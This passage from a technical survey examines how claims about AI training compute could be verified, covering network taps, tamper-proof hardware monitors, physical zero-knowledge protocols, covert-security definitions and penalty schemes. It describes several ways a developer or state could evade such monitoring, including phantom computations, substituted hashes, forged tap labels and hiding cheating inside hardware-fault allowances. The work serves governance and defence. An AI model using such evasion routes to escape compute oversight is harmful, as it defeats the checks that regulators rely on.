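The times for zkLLMPoT are sums of separate tests of the model's main operations, not measurements of one complete proof. Kaizen's figure of 22 minutes comes from its preprint. Liang and colleagues give a later figure of 882 seconds, about 15 minutes.

Unlike the sampled design, Kaizen checks every training iteration. It combines the proofs of all iterations into a single proof of about 1.4 MB, which takes about a tenth of a second to verify however long the training lasted. But the developer still has to prove every iteration. At 15 minutes each for VGG-11, 100,000 iterations would take almost three years, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that any method that proves the whole training process must do more work as the number of iterations grows.

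### Why the developer's own record is not enough

All the commitments in the design so far come from the developer. The proofs show that the committed numbers are consistent with each other, but not that a particular cluster produced them during the declared period. Suppose a cluster carries out a secret run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over three months. The developer could carry out a smaller run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere and publish its hashes over the same three months. Every proof about the smaller run would pass. The developer could also invent commitments for a few steps that never took place and hope that the auditor doesn't sample them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such inventions "phantom computations".

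The proposed remedy is an independent network tap that hashes the traffic between machines. Some of the numbers in the developer's tables also travel over the network, so a step proof can show that the same value appears in both the tables and the hashed traffic. In the example above, the traffic from the secret run would not match the hashes of the smaller one.

The auditor could own the tap, or the developer could use network cards that sign their own records. The paper describes the signed records as weaker because they depend on the card's firmware and supply chain. Neither option captures traffic between GPUs inside the same server. Matching the network's bytes to the developer's tables is also an unsolved problem, since the communication software arranges data differently depending on its settings.

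The soundness argument in Appendix G assumes that the witness is honest, and the appendix explicitly does not address a tap that is compromised or colludes with the developer. In the basic model, the tap labels traffic using a secret key that the auditor doesn't know but the developer may also hold. A developer with the key could compute a valid label for invented traffic, so the auditor would need to receive the labels by a route that the developer couldn't alter.

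## Watching the cluster from outside the chip

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a network tap that each side can check without trusting the other's equipment. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and send hashes of the traffic to the verifier, without observing the chips. They reason that a developer gains little from undeclared work if it can't get the results out of the building, so the device is meant to ensure that outgoing traffic matches declared work. In Baker and colleagues' terms, this helps with claims 1A and 2A. The paper does not address hidden clusters.

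### What the tap records

The device handles traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites the header fields that a sender could fill in freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that headers and timing carry as little information as possible.
2. It hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets together.
3. It sends the hash to the verifier over an optical fiber. A passive splitter, which divides the light between two fibers, gives the developer an identical copy.
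4. Both sides record when the hash arrived, and the developer keeps the original traffic.

With the splitters, the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The developer can recompute each hash from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the verifier's hardware has sent nothing else. Other splitters let the verifier check the developer's hardware in the same way.

The new header values in step 1 come from a joint coin toss. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. The paper doesn't give a UC proof. Such a proof would need to specify a source of outside help for the commitments, since Canetti and Fischlin showed that two parties can't build UC-secure commitments on their own.

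An ordinary hash also hides less than F_com does. Someone can guess a short message, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

### From a hash back to a workload

The developer must later be able to show what produced a hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the cluster answers two prompts in turn with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges this hash, the developer sends a secure facility both prompts, both answers and a note of which tokens the hash covers. Computers there run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the result matches the original hash, the verifier accepts that the cluster did this work.

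The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of them are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however large the cluster is.

The rebuilt packets must match the originals exactly, so the facility has to reproduce the original GPUs' rounding. Proofs about training steps face the same problem. The developer would need to log its software versions, random seeds and which requests the GPUs processed together. Cankaya and colleagues consider imperfect reproduction the main remaining problem in their design, because a verifier can't fully account for output it can't reproduce.

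Even perfect matches would not by themselves show that the cluster did nothing else. The paper argues that after enough successful challenges, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time left for hidden work. But this requires an estimate of how much work the chips could have done, so the verifier must again rely on compute accounting. The paper acknowledges that the chips' utilization would need to be checked separately.

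### A simulation and some estimates

Nobody has built the gateway device, but Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second. They estimate that 100,000 GPUs answering chatbot requests could produce 200 million tokens per second. If each token travels with about 200 bytes of formatting, that is 320 billion bits of traffic per second, about 8,000 times what the simulation handled. Dedicated hardware could probably close this gap. The paper estimates that twelve hashing circuits, using about 13% of one commodity chip, could process 410 billion bits per second.

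Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which the paper estimates is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and sending several tokens in each message would greatly reduce the storage needed.

All these figures are for inference, and training can produce far less outside traffic for the same compute. Meta used roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, but the model's weights take up only about 810 GB, which would pass through the gateway in about 20 seconds at the rate above. Traffic volume is therefore a poor measure of training compute, and the verifier would have to rely on repeating parts of the declared run. Taps on the cables inside the cluster could record traffic between machines during training, but the paper leaves those to later work.

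### A second processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design, flexHEG, that puts the monitor next to the chip. A tamper-proof enclosure contains an AI chip, its memory and a separate guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can also see part of the chip's internal state. The guarantee processor encrypts and signs its reports. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, an independent mechanism erases the device's secrets, including the signing key. A stricter version would also make the AI chip permanently unusable.

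This arrangement could supply a record of all the work a chip does, which G_att lacks. A chip inside a flexHEG enclosure can't receive work that its guarantee processor doesn't monitor, so the signed receipts mentioned earlier could in principle cover all of the chip's time.

Guarantee processors could also combine their records into one claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total. Suppose 10,000 chips each have a receipt for 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which makes 2 × 10²⁵ in all. A missing receipt makes the total too low, and counting one twice makes it too high. Double counting matters even to a regulator enforcing an upper limit, because in compute accounting one declared job would then account for the time of two chips. Receipts therefore need chip identities and dates, and the verifier has to know which chips should have receipts.

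The owner of a set of flexHEG devices could also show that nobody had ever used them to train a model above some compute threshold. This comes much closer to coverage than an ordinary attestation, but it applies only to those devices. Somebody else has to establish that the set includes every chip that matters, and the chips in today's data centers don't have these enclosures.

The proposal describes flexHEG as a way to build a trusted third party. Unlike an ideal functionality, which a cryptographer can assume, a flexHEG device has to be manufactured, so every state involved would need to audit the open-source design, monitor the supply chain, and believe the enclosure could resist a rival state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible but warns that early ones may have to compromise on security.

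### Retrofitting existing data centers

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues against relying on a chip that rival states would both have to trust, partly because new AI hardware takes years to develop. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months, largely with components already on sale.

Nobody has a reliable way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The fingerprinting paper cites a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

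Cankaya's design requires the two sides to agree only about simple physical parts, namely fiber splitters, one-way links and enclosures. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Network taps send hashes to the verifier, much as in the gateway design. When the verifier challenges a hash, the evidence goes to an isolated room inside the developer's data center. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same evidence, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

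Repeating AI workloads takes powerful chips, and these are the hardest to trust. Cankaya therefore divides the job between two machines. A small trusted device gives a fast, untrusted chip the inputs but not the answer that the developer claimed, so the chip can't copy it and has to do the calculation. The trusted device then compares the chip's answer with the claim.

Cankaya doubts that a verified FLOP total would be enough to prevent covert AI development, so the system is meant to identify every forward pass. A regulator who wants only a reliable total may find this excessive, although the same evidence could support that total.

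The most basic objection is that the system needs trusted tracking of chips, even if it doesn't need trusted chips. Without it, a government working with its domestic companies could operate a data center that the verifier didn't know about. When a reader raised this, the author agreed that the problem was very important but considered it outside the design's scope and expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

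The design also depends heavily on physical security, which Cankaya says is a prerequisite. People or sensors would have to monitor the cabling, the perimeter, any unusual radio or acoustic signals, and who enters the data center and what they touch. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the simple parts. Relying on these checks replaces some of the trust in chip makers with trust in guards and inspectors.

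Several engineering questions remain open:

- A data center's outgoing traffic includes logins, file transfers and other customers' data. It is not clear how much of this a developer could reproduce on demand.
- Monitoring a training run would require either a secure perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its much faster internal links. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds.
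- The three sets of computers protect each other only if they don't have the same vulnerabilities, so they need different suppliers and mostly different software.
- The two sides need a procedure for failed checks, which may result from honest faults.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

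### Turning physical operations into ideal functionalities

All these designs depend on physical facts, such as an enclosure being intact or a building having no unmonitored cables. A UC proof is about interacting programs, so how can it account for these facts?

Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014), in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*, answer this by dividing a protocol into two layers. The physical layer contains operations such as sealing a container or taking a measurement. For each operation, they define an ideal functionality that performs it perfectly. The logical layer is the protocol that calls these functionalities, and cryptographers can analyze it like any other hybrid protocol.

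One of their main examples comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, but its owner doesn't want to reveal the design. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead, and explained the method with marbles.

Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice and confirms that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If each bag held 40 marbles and each bucket already held 6,130, Bob finds 6,170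 in both. He learns that the bags were equal, but almost nothing about how many marbles they contained.

In warhead inspections, neutron counts replace the marbles. The owner loads two sets of detectors with the same secret random counts, then exposes one set to the reference warhead and the other to the object under inspection. The inspector sees only the sums of the loaded and measured counts. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates such a comparison with non-electronic detectors.

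As *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* points out, this equipment never measures the sensitive information, so it has none to protect. In the gateway design, by contrast, the developer stores all the sensitive traffic, and the secure facility has to process some of it without leaking it.

### The marble functionality and its proof

Fisch and colleagues model a version of the marble protocol with two pairs of buckets instead of ten. Their ideal functionality stores the contents, holder and state of each container, and announces every operation to all the participants. Its commands include:

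| Command | Physical operation | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Fill a new container | Anyone |
| Seal | Close a container | Its holder |
| Transfer | Hand a container over | Its holder |
| Combine | Pour one container into another | The holder of both, if both are open |
| Open | Count the contents | The holder, if the container is open |
| Force | Break in without permission | Anyone, but the others find out |

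The proof needs a simulator that can show Bob a convincing count without knowing what was in the bags. The simulator runs the protocol with empty bags, so Bob sees a random number r instead of r + 40. If r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9,999, the count in the real protocol is between 40 and 10,039. The two ranges differ only at their ends, so no environment can distinguish them with an advantage greater than 40/10,000, or 0.4%. In general, the advantage is at most n/N, where n is the capacity of a bag and N is the number of possible values of r.

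The paper also gives a protocol that leaks nothing. For each random number r, Alice prepares one pair of buckets with r marbles each and another with r + N. She uses whichever pair will bring the final count to at least N but less than 2N. Every count in that range is then equally likely, whatever the bags contained.

In the protocol with two pairs of buckets, a dishonest Alice can succeed half the time, and she can't repeat the test because it mixes her marbles with others. The ideal functionality therefore has a cheat instruction that lets her succeed with probability up to one half. A specification for sampled proofs of training could use a similar instruction.

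In a digital zero-knowledge proof, the UC simulator has to extract the prover's secret, which is impossible without trusted setup. In the physical version, the prover gives the functionality access to an object and the functionality measures it directly, so the simulator has no secret to extract. Fisch and colleagues conclude that these protocols may depend on physical assumptions but don't fundamentally need trusted setup.

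A training run is harder to inspect because it is over by the time the inspector checks it, and there is no object to measure. Hashing traffic during the run creates something the inspector can examine later. Applying the method would also require a model of the taps, splitters and enclosures, which the fingerprinting paper doesn't provide. Fisch, Freund and Naor (2015), in *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits*, say that the 2014 work did not provide a general theory of how to prove any physical property in zero knowledge.

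### Who vouches for the equipment?

Cryptographers can't show that a real seal behaves like the perfect seal they define. Their model must also include every operation that matters, so that anything else an attacker does is either irrelevant or recognizably malicious. Fisch and colleagues write that this requirement "is not a formal mathematical notion, but a physical assumption."

The device that reads the neutron counts raises the same problem. The inspector fears that the owner's device will give false readings, while the owner fears that the inspector's device will secretly record the exact counts. In one protocol, the owner supplies the device and the inspector tests it. On average, four out of five rounds use counts for which the inspector already knows the right answer, and the device can't distinguish these rounds from the others.

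Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, discuss a more traditional tool, an electronic information barrier that measures the secret but displays only a pass or a fail. Ideally, the barrier would be a trusted third party, but they ask who would supply it in practice and who would have it last before the inspection. People who work on such projects usually conclude that the warhead's owner would supply it, which reassures the owner but makes it extremely difficult for the inspector to confirm that the device works as designed.

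They suggest that the inspector could instead supply a single-use device. The owner carries out the inspection while the inspector watches, and commits to the result. The owner then keeps the device, can take it apart, and reveals the result only once satisfied that the device did only what it was supposed to do. Cankaya's auditing room is a much larger information barrier, and its separate sets of computers are another way to settle who should supply the equipment.

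### A true list and a sealed building

The warhead protocol shows that an object matches the reference, but Glaser and colleagues assume somebody has already confirmed that the reference is a real warhead. The parties must also keep the reference secure between inspections, or that confirmation loses its value.

A scheme for checking compute declarations has to start from similar assumptions. Its specification can assume a true list of all the relevant chips, as G_att assumes a registry of processors, and a sealed building in which every outgoing cable passes through a tap. A proof from these assumptions might show that nobody can make large undeclared use of the listed chips, but it can't show that the list is complete or that the building is sealed.

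This limit follows from how UC defines security. The real protocol and the ideal functionality use the same list, so a cluster missing from it is missing from both worlds and can't help the environment tell them apart. Similarly, if the model of the building omits an unmonitored cable, no attacker in the model can use it.

Such a proof would still be useful because inspectors would learn from it which facts they need to establish. For the gateway device, they would need to confirm that the taps cover every route out of the building. For flexHEG, they would need evidence that the factory followed the design and that the enclosures are intact. For both systems, people would also have to keep the list of chips accurate throughout a training run of several months, as new chips were added and broken ones removed.

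## Guarantees of detection and blame instead of prevention

Arms inspectors usually promise that they will probably catch a violation, and hope that the risk of being caught deters governments from trying. A standard ideal functionality defines a stronger guarantee, under which an attacker can do what the specification forbids only with negligible probability. The sampled proofs of training don't meet that standard, because a cheater might alter only steps that the auditor never samples.

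For such cases, cryptographers have published weaker definitions that let some cheating succeed but specify how likely the honest parties are to notice it and whom they can blame.

### Permission to try cheating

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes "covert" adversaries, who are willing to break any rule but want to avoid detection. Aumann and Lindell introduced this kind of adversary in 2007 and think it fits many business, political and diplomatic settings. Under their definition, the honest parties detect cheating with probability at least ε, a parameter called the deterrence factor. Cheating means achieving something that the ideal world doesn't allow, so a party that merely uses pseudorandom numbers in place of random ones hasn't cheated.

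Aumann and Lindell tie the probability of detection to the probability of successful cheating. If an attacker's strategy successfully cheats with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. A simpler definition that covered only attackers who never risk detection would give no protection against someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk. Nor could any protocol guarantee a 50% chance of catching every attacker, because an attacker may cheat in only 1% of runs and behave honestly in the rest.

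They give three versions of the definition, from weakest to strongest:

- Failed simulation: the simulator may sometimes fail. If an observer can tell the real and ideal worlds apart with probability Δ, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × Δ, apart from a negligible error.
- Explicit cheat: the attacker may send the trusted party a cheat instruction, and receives the honest parties' inputs in return. With probability ε, the trusted party tells the honest parties who cheated. Otherwise, the attacker chooses their outputs.
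- Strong explicit cheat: the attacker receives the honest parties' inputs only if it escapes detection.

Under the failed-simulation version, an attacker can make its cheating depend on the honest party's secret, so that it cheats only when the risk is worthwhile. In both explicit versions, the attacker must decide whether to cheat before it learns anything. Aumann and Lindell explain the advantage of the strongest version with the example of bank robbers, who have less to fear from arrest if they can keep the money. A developer whose secret training run is discovered afterwards is in a similar position, because it still has the model unless somebody makes it delete the weights.

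Accepting some risk of undetected cheating makes protocols more efficient. In one of the paper's two-party protocols, the sender prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the receiver opens all but one to check them. If the parties also split each of the receiver's input bits into as many pieces as there are copies, three copies are enough for ε = 1/2, and ten give about 9/10. The composition theorems cover only protocols that run one after another, so unlike a UC proof, they don't cover a regulator that audits several developers at once.

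### Twelve audits with a one-in-four chance

Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, give a method that catches cheating with probability 1/4, at roughly twice the cost of a protocol for passive attackers. It requires an honest majority. Suppose a monthly compute audit achieved the same detection rate. A developer that cheated every month would escape for a whole year with probability

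(3/4)¹² ≈ 0.03.

The regulator would therefore have a 97% chance of catching it at least once, and 16 audits would raise this to 99%.

This calculation assumes that the audits are independent, so that escaping one doesn't make it easier to escape the next. Fresh random samples help, but don't guarantee this. If a developer has found a flaw in the monitoring equipment that works every time, twelve audits may be no better than one. Cankaya warns that attackers can test their methods in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the reliable ones. A state could afford to do this, so the 97% figure is probably too optimistic for a treaty.

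Repetition also helps only if the developer has to keep cheating. If one false declaration is enough to hide a training run, the chance of detection is still 25%.

### Evidence for a judge

In covert security, the honest party learns that someone cheated but may be unable to prove it. If Bob catches Alice cheating and shows a judge his record of the protocol, Alice can reply that he invented it. In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi worry about a citizen who catches a powerful company but has no evidence that would persuade others. A government that detects a treaty violation could have the same difficulty convincing its allies.

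They add two algorithms to the protocol. Blame turns the honest party's record into a certificate of cheating, and Judgement lets anyone check the certificate and identify the cheater. The definition has three requirements:

- The protocol satisfies the strong explicit-cheat version of covert security, even though the cheater sees the certificate.
- Whenever an honest party detects cheating, its certificate convinces Judgement, except with negligible probability.
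- Nobody can produce a certificate that incriminates an honest party, except with negligible probability.

This requires a setup assumption, namely a public register of everyone's signature-checking keys.

Even if everyone signs every message, the verifier may be unable to prove to others that a developer cheated. Suppose a developer has committed to two records, one of them false, and the verifier may ask to see either. If the verifier asks for the false one, the developer can stop responding. The verifier will be suspicious but won't have a signed falsehood to show anyone.

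Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with signed oblivious transfer. The developer supplies signed answers to both possible questions, and the verifier receives one of them, with its signature, without the developer learning which. The developer can still refuse to take part, but it must decide before the verifier has seen anything. The full version of *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) corrects a technical problem in the section on this construction.

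The certificate must also keep the honest party's inputs secret. Otherwise, a regulator might have to publish its confidential tests to prove that a developer cheated on them.

Public evidence can make a low detection rate sufficient. Let U_h be a party's payoff from honesty, U_c its payoff from successful cheating and U_f its payoff from a failed attempt. Honesty pays better if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

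Suppose honesty is worth 0, successful cheating is worth 100, and being caught by the other party alone is worth −100. Then the probability of detection, ε, must exceed 1/2 to deter cheating. If public exposure makes being caught worth −900, ε only has to exceed 1/10.

### Blaming the right party

Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, bring this kind of accountability into universal composability for general protocols. Their ideal functionality lets an attacker break a chosen security property, but only if a verdict blames somebody. The functionality rejects unfair verdicts, meaning those that are false about who misbehaved.

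A verdict combines statements of the form dis(A), meaning "A is dishonest", using "and" and "or". Suppose a regulator discovers a valid attestation for a training run that never took place. The provider might have extracted a signing key, or the chip maker might have misused one. If the evidence can't distinguish these cases, the strongest fair verdict is

dis(provider) ∨ dis(chip maker),

where ∨ means "or". This is true if either party is guilty, but a regulator can't fine anyone on the strength of it. Individual accountability is stronger and requires the verdict to identify at least one particular party that misbehaved.

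The framework allows several kinds of judge to produce the verdicts. A public judge uses only public information, so anyone can repeat its work. A local judge belongs to one participant and can use that participant's private data, but may give false verdicts if the participant is corrupt. A mandated judge is an outside auditor with access to confidential evidence, and is probably the closest match for an inspectorate examining a developer's logs.

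Accountability can also be a second line of defense. A protocol might prevent a violation as long as most participants are honest, and identify culprits if that assumption fails. To model this, Graf and colleagues add an incorruptible supervisor, which exists only in the model and reports whether an assumption still holds.

The framework works inside existing UC models, so their composition theorems still apply. A judge for a large system can also use reports from the judges of its parts. Protocols that meet such specifications are hard to build in practice. Baum, David and Dowsley say in *(Public) Verifiability for Composable Protocols Without Adaptivity or Zero-Knowledge* that making outputs verifiable in UC has required excessively strong cryptographic tools. The case studies by Graf and colleagues cover consensus services, public-key certificates and key exchange, which are all very different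 from training compute.

All these definitions treat a party as honest if it follows its program. A developer with a faulty GPU may intend to follow the program and still sign a wrong number. In the simplest formal model, that developer has deviated, so a verdict against it can be fair even though it did not cheat.

### Failed checks at an honest data center

When a hash fails to match, the cause could be deliberate evasion, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If cheaters can plausibly blame a malfunction, they have less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of ambiguous technical evidence.

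Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without warning, makes the problem worse. According to Meta (2025), it can go unnoticed for long periods. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million monitored GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or about one per 1.9 million. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta that imply one per 3.2 million.

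At these rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running all year would have between 280 and 450 incidents, or roughly one a day. Suppose each incident spoils one record and a verifier rechecks a random 1% of the records. The verifier should then expect three to five failed checks a year even from an honest developer, so one or two additional failures caused by cheating would not stand out.

The ByteDance rate implies about five incidents per 10 million GPU-hours, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 errors that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated. The true number of wrong results may be higher than the ByteDance rate suggests, because one incident can involve many wrong numbers and ByteDance's system monitored only selected computations.

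A verifier could ask the developer to show that a GPU is faulty, but an honest developer may be unable to. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on one defective GPU, and only one run diverged. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs by repeating the workloads that had exposed them. The failure rates ranged from every attempt to once in 100 million attempts. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Screening new chips wouldn't solve the problem either, since 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation.

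Aumann and Lindell considered a simpler excuse, that a party's computer had crashed. They argued that an honest party could save its messages to disk and resume after restarting, so a cheating party couldn't blame a crash. Silent corruption is different because the saved record may be wrong.

An honest developer's best defense is probably to find faults before the verifier does. ByteDance's monitoring system slowed training by only 0.86%. A developer could commit to its fault reports before learning which records the verifier would check, and the verifier could compare the number of reports with published rates. However, if the verifier accepts some number of faults without question, a developer can use that allowance to hide cheating.

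Verification systems can also raise false alarms. Lei and colleagues point out that in low-precision training, standard checksum tests can flag ordinary rounding as corruption. Cankaya proposes testing a verification system to learn its typical false alarms, then agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by identifying either an error or malice. Which investigations to include is still an open question.

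### Deposits and a committee

OVIG, a system for checking outsourced training, deals with rounding by allowing small differences and with cheating by imposing financial penalties. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a customer who pays a provider to adapt an existing model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, data and training procedure. Honest runs on different types of GPU establish how much the gradients normally vary.
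2. The provider pays a deposit, trains the model and commits to saved states at regular intervals.
3. After the provider has committed, public randomness selects some intervals for checking.
4. A committee repeats those intervals and compares the gradients. If a majority finds a difference above the limit in any interval, the provider loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

The penalty L must be large enough to make honesty the more profitable choice:

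L > [S + (1 − p)V] / (p − η) − R.

Here S is what the provider saves by cheating, V is any private benefit from undetected cheating, p is the chance of detection, η is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, and R is the provider's payment. Suppose R is $1 million, S is $500,000, p is 25%, and η is 0.5%, the value Su and colleagues use. If V is zero, a penalty of about $1.04 million is enough. If V is $100 million, the penalty must exceed $307 million.

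Auditing more intervals also raises the chance of a false rejection. In the worst test across different datasets, the limit wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals, compared with a mean of 0.055%. At the worst rate, an audit of ten intervals would penalize an honest provider about 10% of the time if errors were independent. The limit allows for rounding differences but not defective chips, so a large silent error from a faulty chip could still cost an honest provider its deposit.

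OVIG doesn't count FLOP or detect undeclared runs, and it doesn't keep the training data private during disputes. Its security argument assumes that participants maximize their expected financial payoff and that most committee members are honest.

The payoff assumption is reasonable for a large company, up to a point. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine is €750 million. That might deter a company from hiding a training run to avoid extra safety duties, but perhaps not if it expected the model to earn tens of billions of euros. The regulator could appoint independent laboratories to the committee, and courts could punish members who took bribes.

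Neither assumption fits rival states well. A government may value a military advantage more than any deposit it would agree to pay, and its leaders may care more about staying in power than about the country's expected payoff. Members of an international committee might vote with their allies regardless of the evidence. In a three-state committee that decides by majority, two allies could clear each other of any violation and convict the third. Requiring unanimity, as in Cankaya's auditing room, would let any one party block a verdict.
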